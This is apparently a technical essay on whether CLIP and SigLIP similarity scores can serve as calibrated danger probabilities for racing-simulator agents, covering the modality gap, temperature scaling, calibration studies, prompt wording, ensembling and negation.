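This looks like the yes-or-no probability that a danger score needs, and in a sense it is one. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, worked out what it estimates. For each image the batch holds one matched text and ν unmatched ones, so by Bayes' rule

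P(matched | x, t) = p(t|x) / (p(t|x) + ν p(t)) = ratio(x, t) / (ratio(x, t) + ν)

Setting this equal to the sigmoid gives

a · s(x, t) + b = log ratio(x, t) − log ν

The bias b absorbs log ν, which depends on the batch size and not on how often anything happens in the world. A batch of 16,384 matched pairs also contains about 268 million unmatched ones, so ν is 16,383 and log ν is 9.7. Zhai and colleagues therefore started b at −10. The sigmoid of −10 is about 1 in 22,000, so training began "roughly close to the prior" and avoided a large correction in the first steps.

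They also changed the mix by leaving out unmatched pairs, down to 1.6 for every matched one. Keeping fewer unmatched pairs raised the learned bias and the scores, as the formula predicts. For a pair with a ratio of 1,000, an ideal model would give a probability of 5.8% with the full batch and 99.8% with the reduced one.

SigLIP's probability also describes whether an image and a caption were paired, not whether the caption is true of the image. If a batch contains two photographs of racecars, each captioned "a racecar on the track", training treats each photograph's caption as a mismatch for the other photograph. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is "usually noisy and imperfect". To use the output as a probability of danger, one would have to replace b with a value fitted to driving frames with known outcomes.

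Most users never see this probability. *BiCLIP* (2026), a paper on adapting such models to new kinds of images, notes that zero-shot classification with SigLIP typically applies a softmax to the scores, even though the model was trained with a sigmoid. Because b is the same for every sentence, it cancels in the softmax, and the result depends on the list of sentences, just as CLIP's does.

### Why the cosines sit in a narrow band

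The example frames on the racetrack had cosines of about 0.24 to 0.27, whereas a newcomer might expect a good match to score near 1 and a bad one near 0 or below. Two features of contrastive training explain values like these, one affecting the level of the cosines and the other their spread.

The level of the cosine scores comes from the way CLIP arranges its embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, and named this separation the modality gap. Because of the gap, even the embeddings of a perfectly matched image and caption never point in nearly the same direction. The loss does not penalize this, because a softmax depends only on differences between cosines. If every cosine in a batch rose by 0.3, the probabilities and the loss would stay the same.

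Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's outputs to a narrow cone, and to contrastive training, which then keeps the two cones apart at a distance that the temperature influences. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a simulation that removed the separate cones and other proposed causes still ended with a gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that omit much of what the image contains.

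The gap persists in newer models. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes it as still often pronounced in models of this type, and *BiCLIP* finds it in SigLIP too. It is also hard to remove from a trained model. Some researchers have shifted one set of embeddings towards the other, or deleted the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap. According to the review in *Decipher the Modality Gap*, both approaches can make the model worse at its tasks.

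The narrow spread follows from the temperature. Suppose that in a batch of 32,768, all the wrong texts have a cosine of 0.15 with some image. At a temperature of 0.01, the right text needs a cosine of only 0.254 to get half of the total probability. With a cosine of 0.30, it gets 99%. Pushing the cosines further apart than that would barely lower the training loss. Frames from one racetrack vary much less than images on the internet, so their cosines spread even less.

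### How arbitrary is a cosine?

A more general criticism is that cosines between learned embeddings may not measure similarity at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), by Steck and colleagues, examined linear models like those used to recommend products. Such a model learns a list of numbers u for each user and v for each item, and predicts the user's interest in the item from the dot product u · v. Multiplying the first number in every item's list by 10 and dividing the first number in every user's list by 10 changes none of the predictions.

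Multiplying the first coordinate of each item's embedding by 10 changes the cosines between items. For example, two items with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the multiplication, their embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 0.98. Under one of the training objectives studied, both versions fit the data equally well, so the cosine depends on an arbitrary result of training. With other forms of regularisation (penalties that keep the learned numbers small), the cosine has a definite value, but that value depends on the form chosen.

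Steck and colleagues proved this for linear models only. They expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because training a deep network usually combines several kinds of regularisation. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from taking cosines of embeddings from a model whose training did not account for cosines. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every embedding at length one.

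CLIP meets that condition. Its loss depends on the cosines, so stretching one dimension would change the loss. The proven form of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to the cosine between an image and a sentence.

A milder kind of arbitrariness remains. Rearranged, the formula for the ideal score is

s(x, t) = τ · (log ratio(x, t) + C)

The cosine depends on the temperature and C as well as the image and text. Two ideal models trained on the same data, one with a temperature of 0.01 and the other with 0.07, would give the same ratios. But a sentence that fits a frame 7.4 times better than another would have a cosine 0.02 higher in the first model and 0.14 higher in the second. A cosine of 0.25 therefore cannot be interpreted on its own, and a threshold or budget chosen for one model cannot be used for another without adjustment.

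### Two conversions of the same scores

The rescaling (cos + 1)/2 does not follow from the derivation, and it leaves out both the temperature and C. It maps cosines of 0.25 and 0.23 to 0.625 and 0.615, a difference of only 0.01, although under the ideal reading the ratio differs by a factor of 7.4.

Tetteh and Fleming published the distribution of their danger score in September 2026. It covers 179,672 steps driven by trained cars on FormulaOne-L2, the simulated racetrack with the most obstacles near its checkpoints.

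| | Rescaled danger score | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6257 | 0.251 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0065 | 0.013 |
| Minimum | 0.5940 | 0.188 |
| Danger threshold | 0.5 | 0 |

The threshold of 0.5 lies 19 standard deviations below the mean score. All 179,672 scores were well above it, so using it to label frames as dangerous would have flagged every frame.

The rescaling makes the score look almost constant. CLIP's softmax multiplies cosines by about 100 before exponentiating them. On that scale, the gap between the mean and the lowest score corresponds to a factor of about 570 in the density ratio (strictly, in the geometric mean of the ratios for the four danger sentences). Neither the 1% spread nor the factor of 570 measures how often the cars touched anything.

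Differences between sentences grow in the same way. The softmax's 88% against 12%, for similarities of 0.25 to a safe sentence and 0.23 to a danger sentence, comes from a difference of 0.02 that becomes 2 after multiplication:

e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88

With an ideal model, the 88% is only the probability that the higher-scoring caption came with the frame, assuming that one of the two did and that both captions are equally common. It is also sensitive to error in the cosines, since a change of 0.01 in one of them would move it to 73% or 95%.

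### Ideal models and trained ones

Reading a score as a density ratio assumes that the model has reached the exact minimum of its loss. The arithmetic of the conversions holds for any model, well trained or not. Softmax shares add up to one, an offset common to all the scores cancels, and the rescaling turns 0.25 into 0.625.

No real model can reach the minimum exactly, because it would have to fit the log ratios of all possible images and texts with embeddings of a few hundred numbers each and cosines that cannot exceed 1. Uchiyama and colleagues tested how close training comes, using artificial data for which they knew the true ratios. They replaced captions with 8 or 16 labels, and images with points scattered around one centre per label. Small networks trained with CLIP's loss accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the ratios in all ten settings. Networks trained with SigLIP's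 loss, which in theory yields a yes-or-no probability, were less reliable. They accounted for between 77% and 99% of the variation in eight settings, but only 15% and 9% in the other two.

With real images nobody knows the true ratios, so the evidence is indirect. Uchiyama and colleagues trained new CLIP models on 12 million captioned images, giving more weight to images that an existing CLIP model matched more closely with a sentence such as "A photo of pets". After four to six passes through the data, the weighted model was 2 to 8 percentage points more accurate at recognising pet breeds than an unweighted one. This suggests that the scores carry useful information about relative fit. The experiment doesn't test the size of the ratios, because the weights only had to be proportional to them. In practice the weights weren't proportional either, because the researchers lowered the scale from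 almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. This replaced each ratio with its tenth root, so a ratio of 1,000 became a weight of about 2.

They also say the whole approach rests on a "strong assumption" that the ratios in use are the same as those in the training data. This assumption is doubtful for frames from a racing simulator, because CLIP's training images came from the internet. Training rarely required the model to distinguish one such frame from another, and the formula for the ideal score doesn't describe how the model behaves on them.

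A trained model may favour some sentences regardless of the picture, because C is the same for every sentence at the ideal optimum but may differ between sentences in a real model. Tetteh and Fleming sampled 2,400 frames from 12 videos of trained cars in two driving simulators. In every frame, CLIP's average similarity score was higher for the safe sentences than for the danger sentences, by a margin of at least 0.004. At a temperature of 0.01, a softmax over the two averages would never have put danger above 40%. The frames had no danger labels, and Tetteh and Fleming note that they cannot separate what the pictures show from a built-in offset between the groups of sentences. Fitting a temperature could not remove such an offset, because a positive margin divided by any positive number is still positive, so danger would stay below 50% in every frame.

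## How well calibrated is zero-shot CLIP on labelled images, and what does temperature scaling fix?

Researchers mostly measure CLIP's calibration on classifying the object in a photograph. They take labelled images, apply the usual softmax over one sentence per class, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) from the confidence and accuracy of the top answers. The results do not apply to the rescaled cosine that Tetteh and Fleming used as a danger cost.

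### Current figures

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 4.3% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 version of CLIP on eleven labelled datasets. The average for SigLIP, a newer model trained with a sigmoid loss, was 5.1%. The table gives some of the individual results, along with one from ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

| Test images | CLIP accuracy | CLIP ECE | SigLIP accuracy | SigLIP ECE |
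|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.7% | 2.0% | 75.7% | 4.5% |
| Car models | 65.6% | 4.4% | 90.7% | 0.7% |
| Human actions | 65.2% | 3.0% | 70.8% | 6.9% |
| Textures | 44.3% | 8.2% | 62.9% | 6.3% |
| Satellite images of land use | 42.1% | 7.1% | 41.4% | 16.0% |
| Average of all eleven datasets | 64.0% | 4.3% | 74.1% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8% | 8.3% | 45.1% | 15.9% |

SigLIP's average accuracy is ten points higher than CLIP's, but its calibration is slightly worse. Both models are also much worse calibrated on some kinds of image than on others. SigLIP's confidence is almost exactly right for car models but off by 16 points for satellite images. Satellite images are probably much rarer than cars among captioned pictures on the web, and frames from a racing simulator are probably rare there too.

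An ECE gives the size of the calibration error but not its direction, as *LiST* (2026), a paper on training calibrated networks, points out. CLIP can be overconfident or underconfident. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the ViT-B/16 model was underconfident on Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, where it was right 93% of the time but had an average confidence of roughly 88%.

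### How temperature scaling works

The usual repair comes from Guo and colleagues, and *LiST* describes it as still the most widely adopted method for correcting a finished model. It needs labelled images that played no part in training. For CLIP, the procedure starts from the similarity scores divided by the usual temperature of 0.01. These values are called logits, and z_k is the logit for class k. A single extra number T then divides all of them:

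q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more so.

To choose T, one minimises the log loss over the labelled images, where yᵢ is the correct class of image i:

L(T) = −Σᵢ log q_yᵢ(xᵢ; T)

Each image adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave its correct class, so a confident mistake adds a lot. Suppose a model sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs. The logit of its chosen answer is always 3 higher than the other, which gives a confidence of 95%, but only eight answers are right. The eight correct answers add 0.05 each to the loss and the two mistakes add 3.05 each, for a total of 6.5. The loss is lowest at a temperature of T = 2.16, where the confidence is 80% and the total is 5.0. The confidence now matches the accuracy, and the ten answers are unchanged.

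Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. For a network on ImageNet, they cut it from 5.5% to 1.9%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it overfitted the labelled images. When they fitted a separate scale for each class, the scales were nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration in these networks was evidently a general overconfidence, which dividing every score by the same number can correct.

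Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the images the model will be used on. This assumption is demanding for a zero-shot model, because the main attraction of such a model is that it needs no labelled examples of the new task.

### Three verdicts on CLIP

Earlier studies disagreed about whether CLIP is well calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared several families of image classifiers on ImageNet, using 10,000 labelled images to fit temperatures and 40,000 to test the models. CLIP was given only the class names, while every other model had been trained on ImageNet's training images. They concluded that CLIP was "well-calibrated given its accuracy", based on two CLIP models, both from OpenAI.

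In *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion, that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated. They tested nine CLIP models on three datasets with several prompts. None of the models was trained on OpenAI's data. Seven were trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web, and had ECEs between 3.2% and 6.7%. The other two were trained on much smaller collections and had ECEs close to 27%.

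Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, extended their earlier comparison with other classifiers to 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 fine-tuned ones, and again found mixed results. Models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were clearly worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers before temperature scaling, but after it, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy.

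Much of the disagreement comes from training data. Tu and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained on different datasets. Their ECEs ranged from 6% to 13% before temperature scaling and from 5% to 8% after it. The two models trained on unfiltered LAION data improved from 13% to 5%, while a model trained on CommonPool-L got slightly worse, going from 6% to 7%. Filtering the training data for quality generally raised accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration.

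The verdicts are also based on different standards. Minderer and colleagues compared CLIP with other networks of similar accuracy, while Levine and colleagues compared it with perfect calibration. An ECE of 4% to 5% counted as miscalibration in 2023, but Liang and colleagues consider the 4.3% in their own tests good calibration.

Small differences in ECE may also come from the way it is computed. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, and Levine and colleagues used 10 bins of equal width. With more bins, each holds fewer images, so chance adds more to the measured error. With 40,000 images in 100 bins, for example, each bin holds 400. If a model's confidence in one of these bins is 50% and exactly right, its measured accuracy will still differ from 50% by about 2 percentage points on average. Minderer and colleagues found that, because of this effect, the more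 accurate models in one family of networks appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

### Does one temperature carry over to new tasks?

Levine and colleagues fitted the temperature T once for each CLIP model, on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of {}", and applied it to other datasets and prompts. For the two models they examined closely, the best values were about 1.55 and 1.35, and each stayed nearly the same across prompts and across datasets with between 10 and 397 classes. The table compares the average ECE over three datasets using this single temperature with the average using a temperature fitted on labelled images from each test dataset.

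| Model and training data | Uncorrected | T from ImageNet | T from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 3.7% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC15M | 26.7% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50, CC12M | 26.6% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

The borrowed temperature improved calibration for every model, but fitting the temperature on labels from the task itself improved it more. With the borrowed temperature, the two poorly calibrated models still had calibration errors of 6% to 8%.

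Tu and colleagues found a similar benefit on harder images. Temperatures fitted on half of ImageNet's validation photographs also improved CLIP's calibration on other collections, including drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. On ImageNet-A, calibration improved for CLIP models but not clearly for the other models. CLIP is unusual in this respect, because corrections fitted on one kind of image often fail on another.

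The same temperature does not work equally well for every model. *Language as a Label* (2025), a study of everyday human postures, applied a shared temperature to several models. SigLIP remained comparatively miscalibrated, while OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, which are trained with a softmax, did better. The paper attributes this to SigLIP's training, in which the sentences do not compete with each other. When Tu and colleagues gave each model its own temperature, the ECE of two SigLIP models fell from 8% to 5% and from 7% to 4%, about as low as CLIP's. Some models stay poorly calibrated even with their own temperature. The ECE of ViTamin-L, the most accurate model in the same comparison, fell only from 21% to 17%.

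A T of 1.55 would raise the danger probability of a frame with similarities of 0.25 (safe) and 0.23 (danger) from 12% to 22%. But that T comes from object-classification tests.

### What a temperature cannot change

For one safe and one danger sentence, or the averages of two groups, the softmax is a sigmoid of the margin m:

P(danger) = σ(−m / (0.01 · T))

Changing T stretches or compresses this curve around m = 0, where the probability is 50% for every T. A frame with a smaller margin always gets a higher danger probability than one with a larger margin, so the ranking of frames and the AUC stay the same.

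Suppose 900 of 1,000 frames match the safe sentence better than the danger sentence by 0.02, and 1% of them end in contact. The other 100 match the danger sentence better by 0.01, and 20% of them end in contact. Minimising the log loss on all 1,000 frames gives a temperature of T = 0.65.

| Frames | Margin | Share that end in contact | Danger probability at T = 1 | At the fitted T = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
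| 900 | 0.02 | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 20% | 73% | 82% |

Both groups' probabilities were too high at the start. Lowering T brings the large group's probability closer to the truth but pushes the small group's further from it, because the two groups lie on opposite sides of m = 0. The ECE for danger, the usual summary of calibration, falls from 15% to 9%, even though the small group, which matters most for safety, now has a probability more than four times too high. Raising T would not fix this, since no value can bring those 100 frames below 50%. The AUC stays at 0.80 throughout.

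In the example, multiplying the logit of danger by 1.07 and then adding a constant of −2.46 gives exactly 1% and 20%. The scale was already almost right, and nearly all of the error came from the missing constant. Platt scaling, an older method, fits both the scale and the constant.

With three or more sentences, changing the temperature can change the order of two images, although Jiang and colleagues prove that it never changes the order of the classes within one image. Suppose frame A has similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.15 to three sentences, and frame B has 0.25, 0.235 and 0.235. At a temperature of 0.01, the first sentence gets 73% in frame A and 69% in frame B. At 0.005, it gets 88% and 91%. For a danger score based on a long list of sentences, like the one that Avena and colleagues built for dashcam clips, a new temperature may therefore raise or lower the AUC.

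### Fine-tuning and test-time tuning

In tests by Tu and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy but also its calibration error on every test set. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and LP-FT, which trains a new final layer before the rest of the network, increased the error slightly, and temperature scaling corrected it. FLYP, which continues training with CLIP's own contrastive loss, left the models overconfident even after scaling. CoOp and PromptSRC, which learn the prompt instead of retraining the whole network, largely preserved calibration.

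Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) uses no labels, so it can't check whether CLIP's predictions are right. For each test image, it makes 64 altered copies and keeps the 10% on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the numbers that encode the prompt to concentrate the average prediction over those copies on fewer classes. Liang and colleagues found that TPT raised the ViT-B/16 model's average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2% but also raised its ECE from 4.3% to 11.3%.

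Jiang and colleagues separated TPT's effect on confidence from its effect on the answers. On ImageNet-A, TPT left the top answer unchanged for 83% of images. Accuracy on these images could not change, but average confidence rose by 12.9 points and ECE by 10.5. Other methods that adapt CLIP during use had the same effect, some more strongly. TPS, which shifts the embeddings of the class sentences, had an average ECE of 28.5% on four variants of ImageNet, compared with 5.0% for the unadapted model.

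Ordinary temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted beforehand on labelled source data, had mixed results. It halved the expected calibration error (ECE) of TPS, to 14.1%. But the same kind of correction raised the ECE of TDA, a method that stores features of earlier test images, from 1.5% to 11.0% on artistic renditions of objects.

Both 2026 papers therefore propose using the original model's confidence as a guide. Liang and colleagues choose a temperature for each image that brings the tuned model's confidence close to the zero-shot model's. This lowered the average ECE of TPT from 11.3% to 4.3% and kept the gain in accuracy. But when the original model is poorly calibrated, matching its confidence can make calibration worse. On Caltech101, where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident, an adaptation method called DPE had reduced the ECE from 5.1% to 1.7%, but the method of Jiang and colleagues,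 which restores the original level of uncertainty, raised it to 5.4%.

Training methods that keep CLIP frozen avoid these problems. If someone adapts CLIP to a racetrack to make its danger scores more accurate, the published figures for the zero-shot model no longer apply.

### From many object classes to one rare event

ImageNet suits a softmax because each photograph has one correct label, the list contains every possible label, and the validation set has equal numbers of photographs per class. Sentences about driving meet none of these conditions, so low calibration error on ImageNet is weak evidence that a softmax over danger sentences is well calibrated.

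Class-wise ECE, a stricter measure than top-answer ECE, compares the probability of each class with how often that class occurs, then averages over classes. Liang and colleagues report a class-wise ECE of 0.04% for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet. This low figure is weak evidence of good calibration, because each class makes up only 0.1% of the photographs. A model that gave some class a probability of zero for every photograph would have an error of 0.1% on that class, so 0.04% is two fifths of the error from missing a class completely. The average is also insensitive to large changes in confidence. After TPT, the top-answer ECE on ImageNet rose from 2.0% to 10.6%, while the class-wise ECE stayed at 0.04%.

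The classes in these studies are objects, scenes, textures, human actions and types of land use. Human actions are the closest to events, and the ECE for them was 3.0% for CLIP and 6.9% for SigLIP. But people can usually recognise an action such as playing the violin from a single picture, while whether a car will hit a barrier depends on facts that the picture may not show. CLIP gives the same score to two identical frames with a barrier 5 metres ahead, even if the car is moving at 20 metres per second in one and 2 metres per second in the other. In ten steps of 40 milliseconds, the faster car would cover 8 metres and hit the barrier unless it braked or turned, while the slower car would cover 0.8 metres and not reach it.

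A single probability could still be calibrated for such frames as a group. If half of them end in contact, 50% is correct on average. But if the agent learns to slow down and only one frame in twenty ends in contact, the correct probability falls to 5%, even though the picture, the sentences and the similarity score haven't changed. A temperature fitted on ImageNet cannot correct for this, because the correct label of an ImageNet photograph doesn't depend on how an agent behaves.

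## How much does the wording of the prompts change the score?

Rewording a prompt changes its embedding but not the image's, so two prompts that mean the same thing to a reader can give the same frame different scores. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, even a 0.01 change in one prompt's cosine similarity to the image changes the odds between two prompts by a factor of about 2.7.

Most of the evidence comes from classifying photographs, where the prompts share a template, such as "a photo of a {class}", and differ only in the class name.

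### Templates with equal accuracy and unequal calibration

Yoon and colleagues ran CLIP with 80 templates that its developers wrote, from "a bad photo of the {class}" to "a tattoo of a {class}". On photographs of car models, many templates gave similar accuracy but clearly different expected calibration errors (ECE). A larger set of 320 templates showed the same pattern on eleven datasets.

No template gives the best calibration on every dataset. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, changing "a photo of a" to "an example of" lowered the ECE on pets from 5.9% to 2.5% but raised it on everyday objects from 4.3% to 7.9%, and accuracy fell on both. Levine and colleagues found that the best temperature for a given model hardly changes between prompts, but using one temperature for every template does not make them equally well calibrated.

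Yoon and colleagues traced the differences to how widely the class sentences spread out in the embedding space. They measured this with the average text feature dispersion (ATFD):

ATFD = (1/K) Σₖ ‖tₖ − t̄‖

Here tₖ is the embedding of the sentence for class k, t̄ is the average of all K embeddings, and the bars stand for distance. Among templates with close to the best accuracy, those with higher dispersion tended to have lower ECE, with an average correlation of −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16.

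They argue that elaborate wording weakens the class name's effect on the sentence's embedding. Embeddings for different classes were close together with the poorly calibrated template "the nearest shape in this image is", but grouped by class with the well-calibrated "this is a photo of". An image's scores for two classes differ by v · (t₁ − t₂), where v is the image's embedding and t₁ and t₂ are the sentences' embeddings, so only the part where t₁ and t₂ differ can separate the classes.

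This explains why dispersion affects confidence, but not why more dispersion should always improve calibration. Moving the sentences apart tends to make the softmax probabilities more extreme, which improves calibration if the model is underconfident and worsens it if the model is overconfident.

### Methods that push the sentences apart

Yoon and colleagues used their finding to repair test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adjusts the prompt for each image and makes CLIP overconfident. Their method, C-TPT, adds a term to the tuning objective that rewards dispersion. It cut TPT's average ECE from 11.6% to 5.1% on the ViT-B/16 model.

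Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *O-TPT* that ATFD can be high even when some class sentences are close together, because it measures their distance from the average rather than from each other. Suppose two of four class sentences share one embedding and the other two share the opposite one. The average is then at the origin and the ATFD is 1, its maximum, although CLIP cannot distinguish the classes within either pair. O-TPT instead penalises the squared cosine between the embeddings of every two class sentences, which pushes them towards right angles. *A-TPT* (2025) maximises the smallest angle between any two.

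Some classes should be close together. *SoC* (Fillioux, Chakraborty et al., 2026) gives the example of a satellite image of annual crop land. Unadapted CLIP wrongly chose "permanent crop land", but it scored the two classes almost equally. O-TPT pushes the most similar sentences apart hardest, so it made the same mistake with more confidence. The SoC method limits the push on very similar pairs. With the larger ViT-L/14 model, it had an ECE of 3.2% on satellite images, compared with 17.7% for O-TPT.

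Fillioux and colleagues also offer a theorem that separating the class sentences raises a lower bound on confidence for every image. The theorem is false as stated, because an image equally similar to two class sentences gets 50% for each, however far apart the sentences are. The bound does hold for an image whose embedding coincides with that of a class sentence, but the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings rules that out in practice. Only the experiments therefore support SoC.

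The table combines Liang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on ViT-B/16 with Fillioux and colleagues' results on ViT-L/14. Both are averaged over eleven datasets.

| Method | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 64.0% | 4.3% | 71.1% | 5.1% |
| TPT | 65.2% | 11.3% | 72.0% | 14.9% |
| C-TPT | 64.6% | 5.2% | 72.1% | 10.0% |
| O-TPT | 64.1% | 4.8% | 71.4% | 7.7% |
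| A-TPT | 64.1% | 4.3% | – | – |
| SoC | 64.0% | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.4% |

These methods mostly reverse the loss of calibration that tuning caused. None of them is clearly better calibrated than CLIP with the plain template "a photo of a". Sharifdeen and colleagues reported that O-TPT was better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.2%, but Liang and colleagues measured its ECE at 4.8%.

*Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) got better results by changing what TPT optimises. TPT makes the average prediction over altered copies of an image more confident. The new method pulls the prediction for the original image towards that average, and leaves it uncertain when the copies disagree. On ten datasets it had an ECE of 3.7% and an accuracy of 65.7%, compared with 4.7% and 63.4% for unadapted CLIP. *D-TPT* (2025), which targets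 a few dominant dimensions of the embeddings, also concludes that dispersion is not the only thing that matters.

Wording also matters after tuning. Fillioux and colleagues started O-TPT and SoC from 18 different templates, and the ECE of both methods depended on the template.

Unlike the prompts in all these tests, a prompt bank about danger has no template or class names. But its sentences share a subject and many words, as in "the racecar is centered on the track" and "the racecar is off the track". Judging by the results on photographs, this shared wording may make the safe and danger embeddings more similar, but nobody has established how that affects the calibration of a danger score.

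### Three ways to average sentences

Prompt ensembling means averaging several wordings instead of searching for the best one. CLIP's developers found that the template "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and that averaging 80 templates added another 3.5. Across 36 datasets, better prompts and ensembling together gained almost 5 points, about as much as using four times the computing power. Part of the gain comes from context, which helps with ambiguous labels such as "crane", the name of both a bird class and a construction machine class in ImageNet.

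One can average the embeddings, the scores or the probabilities. With P sentences for a class, averaging the scores gives

(1/P) Σₚ v · tₚ

Averaging the embeddings gives the same number, unless one then rescales the average embedding to length one, like any other CLIP embedding. In that case the result is the average score divided by r, the length of the average embedding before rescaling. If every two of the P sentences have a cosine of c with each other,

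r = √((1 + (P − 1)c) / P)

The more varied the sentences, the smaller r, the length of their averaged embedding, and the higher the rescaled score. In an invented example, a frame has an average similarity of 0.25 to four safe sentences and to four danger sentences. Averaging the scores and applying a softmax gives a 50% probability of danger. But the safe sentences have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and the danger sentences only 0.6, because there are more ways to crash than to drive well. Averaging and rescaling the embeddings therefore gives scores of 0.271 for safety and 0.299 for danger, which a softmax at a temperature of 0.01 turns into a 94% probability of danger.

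Averaging the probabilities means applying a softmax to each pair of safe and danger sentences, then taking the mean. If one pair gives danger 99% and another gives 50%, the mean is 74.5%. Averaging the scores before the softmax gives 91%, because the difference between two scores is a log odds, and 99% is much further from 50% in log odds than in probability. A single pair with an extreme result therefore has more influence when the scores are averaged than when the probabilities are.

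### Weighting the sentences

An equal average gives bad templates as much weight as good ones. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, looked for weights that need no labelled images. They started by favouring templates that match the images closely. To measure the match for each template, they took every image's highest score over all classes and averaged these scores over the images.

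This ranked some odd templates highly, such as "a example of a person practicing {}", which was in the top ten for ImageNet. Allingham and colleagues suggest two causes. Words common in the training captions, such as "person", may score high on almost any picture. The test pictures also often contain people even when the class is a place, such as a bowling alley.

To correct for both, they averaged each sentence's scores over 20,000 web images and over the test images, then subtracted the mean of the two averages from its scores. With this correction, a template ranks highly only if it matches particular images better than it matches images in general. They then set the weights with a softmax over the corrected rankings, which keeps the many poor templates from dominating. The weighted ensemble was more accurate than both an equally weighted ensemble and hand-picked templates on ImageNet,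 four ImageNet variants and eleven specialised datasets.

Subtracting a sentence's average score would also make sense for danger sentences, since one that scores high on every frame doesn't help distinguish between frames. But the correction ignores how often danger occurs, so a typical frame could get a 50% probability of danger on any road, as with the rule for fitting the confidence gate. The weights have a similar limitation because they favour wording that fits the images, and on a drive with few dangerous moments, the wording that fits best may have nothing to do with danger.

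### What averaging does to calibration

Averaging scores across prompt wordings can raise accuracy but worsen calibration. Yoon and colleagues averaged the scores from four nearly identical templates: "a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the". On the ViT-B/16 model, average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.2%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 4.4% to 5.8%. The ECE was higher on nine of the eleven datasets.

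The result for ResNet-50 is similar. Its average ECE stayed at 5.6% because large decreases on textures and satellite images, and a smaller one on aircraft, offset increases on the other eight datasets. If confidence stays the same, a gain in accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident model and raises that of an underconfident one.

Averaging also removes only the errors on which the sentences differ. Suppose each sentence's score has an error with a standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two sentences have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

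σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/P)

If the error from each sentence's wording has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the errors are uncorrelated, averaging the scores from four sentences halves the error to 0.005, and averaging 80 reduces it to about 0.001. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging four sentences reduces the error only to 0.0092, and averaging 80 reduces it to 0.0090.

The scores for danger sentences about the same track probably have highly correlated errors. The sentences mention the same car, and CLIP compares them all with the same still picture, which doesn't show how fast the car is moving. An error shared by the safe and danger sentences cancels in the margin, but adding more danger sentences doesn't remove an error that affects only them.

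### Negation

Safe driving partly means that nothing bad happens, so people tend to describe it with words such as "no" and "without". For example, Tetteh and Fleming's racetrack prompt bank includes "the car is driving efficiently without collisions" among its safe sentences.

CLIP handles negation badly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, a model must match an image to one of four descriptions, which differ in what they list as present or absent. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right description named what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it named what was missing, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

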